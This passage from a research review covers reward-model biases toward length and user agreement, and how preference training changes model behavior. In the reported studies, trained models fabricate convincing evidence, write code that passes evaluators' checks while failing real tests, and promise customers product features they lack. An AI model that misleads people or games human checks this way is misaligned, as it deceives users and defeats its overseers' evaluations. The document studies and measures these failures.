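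Their proposed remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a reference response of similar length, so the results don't have to be corrected for length afterwards. With this method, win rates based on GPT-4's judgments came within about one point of those based on people's. They also used it to test Tülu 2 models before and after preference training, which raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. Most of that gain was therefore not due to length, unlike the gain in reward that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT.

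### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and some seem to have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

The tests used grade-school math problems, where a solution can become longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, a small language model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

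| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Verbose correct solution (%) | Verbose, after the fix described below (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7 percent in the second column came from choosing the longer text. The four newer models did much better on concise solutions, but padding made all of them more likely to prefer the wrong answer. The accuracy of AllenAI's model fell almost to chance.

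A reward model can reasonably penalize padding, but it should still score a wordy correct answer above a concise wrong one. The newer models don't seem to penalize length in general. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation between length and score had an average absolute value of only 0.10 across the five models.

The researchers also found a fix that takes little compute. For each reward model, they took the average of its internal activations on verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average on concise ones. The difference is a direction that roughly represents verbosity. Removing that component from the activations before the model computes a score makes the score depend less on verbosity. This recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models and lowered RewardBench 2 scores by less than a point on average. It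 also stopped DeBERTa from relying on verbosity, but its accuracy was still about chance.

The same method did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without also making the models favor the user's answer less when it was right.

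Reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", they preferred it to the wrong answer less often, with an average drop of 22.6 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judge answers more accurately when the wording reflects the model's confidence. Training an assistant with these reward models would instead reward it for sounding certain, even when its confidence is low.

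## What training on approval does to a model: three experiments

A reward model's preferences affect users only if an assistant learns them in training. Researchers have tested this by training small models and comparing their answers before and after. These models are far weaker than current assistants, but the training methods are common.

### More approval, same accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether preference training makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a version of Llama 2 7B read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek Coder 7B wrote programs to solve algorithm problems. A program was correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average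 of 34.

For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two different reward models. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

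Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers to the questions, with the passage available and three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether the model had given an answer before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
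|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the model failing different problems.

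In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time. Wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points while approval rose by only 6.0, so people had not simply become more lenient. If accuracy stayed the same, they must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

Less effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540). The decline affected 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward.

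The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. Before training, the model already made up evidence, but an argument might begin by defending one option and end by supporting the other, which was easy to notice. After training, one person agreed with a wrong answer about open-access journals because of its "statement and statistics", which the researchers describe as fabricated. This resembles the persuasion experiments, where specific claims swayed people whether or not they were accurate.

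The programs, though, became harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on their own tests instead of following the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. Training on approval favors whatever gets past the check, so it doesn't always make output more fluent. Here the reward didn't depend on readability.

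As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness, giving a reward of 1 only if the answer was right or the program passed all of its tests. On a subset of 160 problems, accuracy improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the approval rewards. In the question task, the explanations were often unconvincing and left people unsure, because the reward had depended only on the answer. These results are good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem. The factuality rewards discussed earlier are also based on correctness, but they use automatic fact-checking instead of an answer key.

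The programming result is less informative about human approval than the other two, because its reward was a pair of weak tests. The time limits also affected the results, since someone with an hour to read the passage would catch more errors. But people who rate responses for developers, or who vote on a public site, often spend even less time than these evaluators did.

### Indifference to truth

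The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this definition to language models and looked for four forms of bullshit.

| Form | Meaning | Example from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text with no substance | "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone" |
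| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" (the risks are high) |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a firm claim | "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases" |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | "Our drone delivery system enables significant reductions in delivery time" |

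Of these, empty rhetoric is closest to elaboration. Paltering is harder to detect with the metrics in earlier sections, because every claim in it can be new, specific and true.

The main experiment simulated an online shop. A customer who could see the prices of three products asked an assistant which of them had a certain feature. In the assistant's list of product features, the researchers either marked the cheapest product as having the feature, marked it as lacking the feature, or left the matter open. They compared two small Llama models with versions trained to satisfy users. The table shows how often each model told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after that training.

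| What the assistant's list said | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 76.5 → 94.5 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 → 84.5 | 22.3 → 79.1 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 → 67.9 | 18.8 → 70.9 |

After training, both models usually promised the feature regardless of what was on the list. In the same shop, the share of responses that evaluators gave the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

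One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles, and asked for the cheapest. The list showed the filter on two models, at $302 and $363, and gave no filter information for a third, at $268. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended the $302 model. After training, it recommended the $268 model as one that "may meet your requirement". It then correctly described that model as corded and bagless, without mentioning that it had no information about the filter. Counting new, true claims would raise the response's score for those details, while checking it against a list of vital facts, like the nuggets used in TREC, would show that it left out the one the customer asked about.

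### The Bullshit Index

A false promise could also come from confusion about the product. To separate confusion from indifference, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their *Bullshit Index* is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where *r* is the correlation between these beliefs and what the model told customers, with 1 for "it has the feature" and 0 for "it doesn't". An index near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. Suppose three assistants have the same beliefs about four products.

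| Belief that the product has the feature | Assistant A says | Assistant B says | Assistant C says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | No | No |
| **Index** | **0.01** | **0.35** | **0.86** |

An assistant that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0.01, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, but it means a low index doesn't guarantee honesty. The correlation is undefined for an assistant that says yes to everything, even though its claims don't depend on its beliefs at all.

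In the shop experiment, training raised the index by 0.285 (95 percent interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model still had the relevant information but reported it less faithfully. That seems fair, although the probability of a one-word answer is an imperfect measure of belief.

The index is less informative in the paper's analysis of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, where it was 0.987 and 0.952 respectively. That analysis used only cases in which the assistant's instructions stated a product's drawback, so all the statements tested were true. If a model believes nearly all of them, its beliefs hardly vary, and their correlation with its claims can be close to zero whatever it tells customers.

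### How far to trust the labels

The researchers used an LLM judge, o3-mini, to count the four forms of bullshit in the shop, in answers to political questions, and in BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommend products. The table shows the increases after training. The paper writes them as percentages, but they are probably percentage points, since its charts show shares of responses.

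| Form | Shop | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The researchers checked the judge against 1,200 people, with ten people judging each of 30 responses for each form. The people hardly agreed with one another, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. They also saw only the conversation, not the assistant's private information, so they often couldn't tell what a paltering response had left out.

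The judge matched the majority verdict on 90 percent of the responses for unverified claims, 83 percent for weasel words, and 70 percent for each of the other two forms. Because there were only 30 responses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 70 percent figure runs from about 52 to 83 percent. Much of the agreement on weasel words could have arisen by chance, because most responses got the same label. After correction for chance, that agreement was 0.21.

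Liang and colleagues emphasize that the judge was always right when at least 80 percent of people agreed. But those are the easy cases, and there may not have been many of them, since people agreed so little overall. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's verdict and reasoning first, and 89 to 96 percent agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably influenced them.

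The labels are therefore too unreliable for judging single responses. They are more useful for comparing averages, since random mistakes would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. However, a judge that reacted to the trained model's style could still exaggerate the change. The false promises are stronger evidence because a language model only had to report what the assistant had said about one feature, and the researchers knew the truth.

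The increase in empty rhetoric is compatible with the Canopy Entropy results, in which longer responses from fine-tuned models were usually not more predictable. That study measured how predictable the text was, and empty rhetoric can be unpredictable. For example, a model can praise a red car in many unpredictable ways without adding any information about it.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each form hurt the customer's purchase, holding the other three constant. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training. Unverified claims did about the same harm before training (−0.58 on the study's scale of benefit to the customer) and after it (−0.53), while the harm from paltering nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89. These estimates depend on the judge's labels, and the researchers didn't assign the four forms at random, but they suggest that customers lost more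 from missing or invented facts than from padding.

One likely cause is that people gave feedback before finding out whether the advice was good. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* (2025) recommends simulating the outcome before asking for feedback, and reports that this greatly reduced the problem in a related study. The coffee seller, for example, would rate the response after learning that national coffee sales had not fallen.

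### A penalty for length

Developers who know that a reward model favors long responses can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when they do. If *R* is the reward model's score for a response and *n* its number of tokens, the model trains on

$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where *λ* sets the price of 100 tokens. Suppose a response of 200 tokens scores 12 and a response of 150 tokens scores 10.

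| *λ* | Long response | Short response | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | Long |
| 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Neither |
| 8 | 12 − 16 = −4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Short |

The formula penalizes every token equally. With *λ* at 8, a 13-token sentence incurs a penalty of about one point whether it repeats the question or warns that a figure comes from a single blog.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent Skywork reward model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. They ran the training four times for each value of *λ*.

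| | Before training | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

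The penalty controlled length as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. But with the larger penalty, the model answered far fewer open questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible.

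Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a bias moving from length to confidence. They argue that a model trained to be brief drops hedges because hedges use up tokens and, as Fein and colleagues found, reward models already score hedged answers lower. This is plausible, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points mostly because accuracy fell. Higher confidence accounts for only 4 of the 19 extra points, and dropping hedges doesn't obviously explain why more answers were wrong. The researchers didn't check whether the trained model declined more questions, which would also lower its accuracy, though they think this unlikely.

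The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95 percent interval for the 41 percent accuracy is 29 to 52 percent. The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but not that every penalty will.

A length penalty could also make a model more agreeable, because telling people that they are wrong seems to take more words. In the same paper, the researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. But in the training experiment, how often the model gave up correct answers under pushback did not change significantly.

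### Why a fixed test can miss a relocated bias

Researchers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses with the reward model. If the scores no longer rise with length, the correction appears to have worked. But during training the assistant writes new responses, and how they change depends on which features tend to occur together in its own writing.

Suppose a reward model gives equal credit for length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters. Before the reward is corrected for length, training pushes the assistant to write more, which also changes any trait that correlates with length in its writing. For example, if its longer responses usually sound less confident, the push for length also lowers confidence. The correction removes this push, so confidence goes back up.

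In a simplified mathematical setting, Lamparth and colleagues show that the correction changes the average of another feature by

$$\Delta = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between length and that feature in the starting model's responses, and *β* is the strength of the training's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table applies the formula to four starting models, with *β* equal to 1. The correlations are adapted from the researchers' proof.

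| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias relocated, quality lower |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrected |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed test responses are the same in every row, so the test gives the same result each time. Adding more measurements to the test, even the true quality of every fixed response, wouldn't distinguish the rows, because they differ only in the starting model's writing, which the test doesn't measure.

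The proof shows that such a test can't guarantee success, not that corrections usually fail. It also assumes that the fixed responses come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model and *β* is known, researchers can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to the responses that training would make more likely, though the estimate can be unreliable.

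The researchers also retested a published correction that subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. Over all the responses to a set of AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But choosing a response to a prompt involves comparing only the responses to that prompt. Within single prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and several of the reward models now gave shorter responses higher scores. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the correction improved the choice for two of them, worsened it for two, and made no clear difference for the fifth. The differences were small, at most 1.8 points from an even split.

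The method from Fein and colleagues, which removes a single direction from a reward model's activations, did better in the same test. It improved the choices of four reward models but worsened those of AllenAI's model.

To check whether a correction removed a bias or just moved it to another feature, Lamparth and colleagues recommend briefly training an assistant with the corrected reward, or having the reward model pick from many of the assistant's responses. Researchers should then measure quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeat the test with a different starting model. This covers only the features researchers think to measure, so a bias could still move to one they don't.

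None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed provided this evidence. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only in the new tests. Papers on another 12 reported that quality improved after training, but didn't report enough about other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure the change in quality after training. No study in the survey measured how confident the trained assistant sounded.

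### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the default behaviors in the first version, from 2024, included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" and "Express uncertainty". The length-penalty experiment shows how training a model for efficiency could discourage it from expressing uncertainty, since a warning uses tokens just as padding does.

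A written rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it trains its models to follow the document but that those in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. In March 2026, OpenAI published results from its own compliance test, in which the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. It attributes part of the improvement over older models to changes in the Model Spec after those older models were trained.

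*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent discrepancies. Its main analysis compared each company's models with that company's guidelines and used the company's own models as judges, so the results could reflect the biases of LLM judges, including a preference for longer responses.

Results like these cover many kinds of behavior and don't show how often the models pad their responses. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that it can be unclear whether a behavior named in a developer's guidelines has a matching evaluation. YapBench tests length more directly, and GPT-5, now an older model, wrote far too much on it when the user's message was unclear. The 2024 list also had a rule for that situation: "Ask clarifying questions when necessary".
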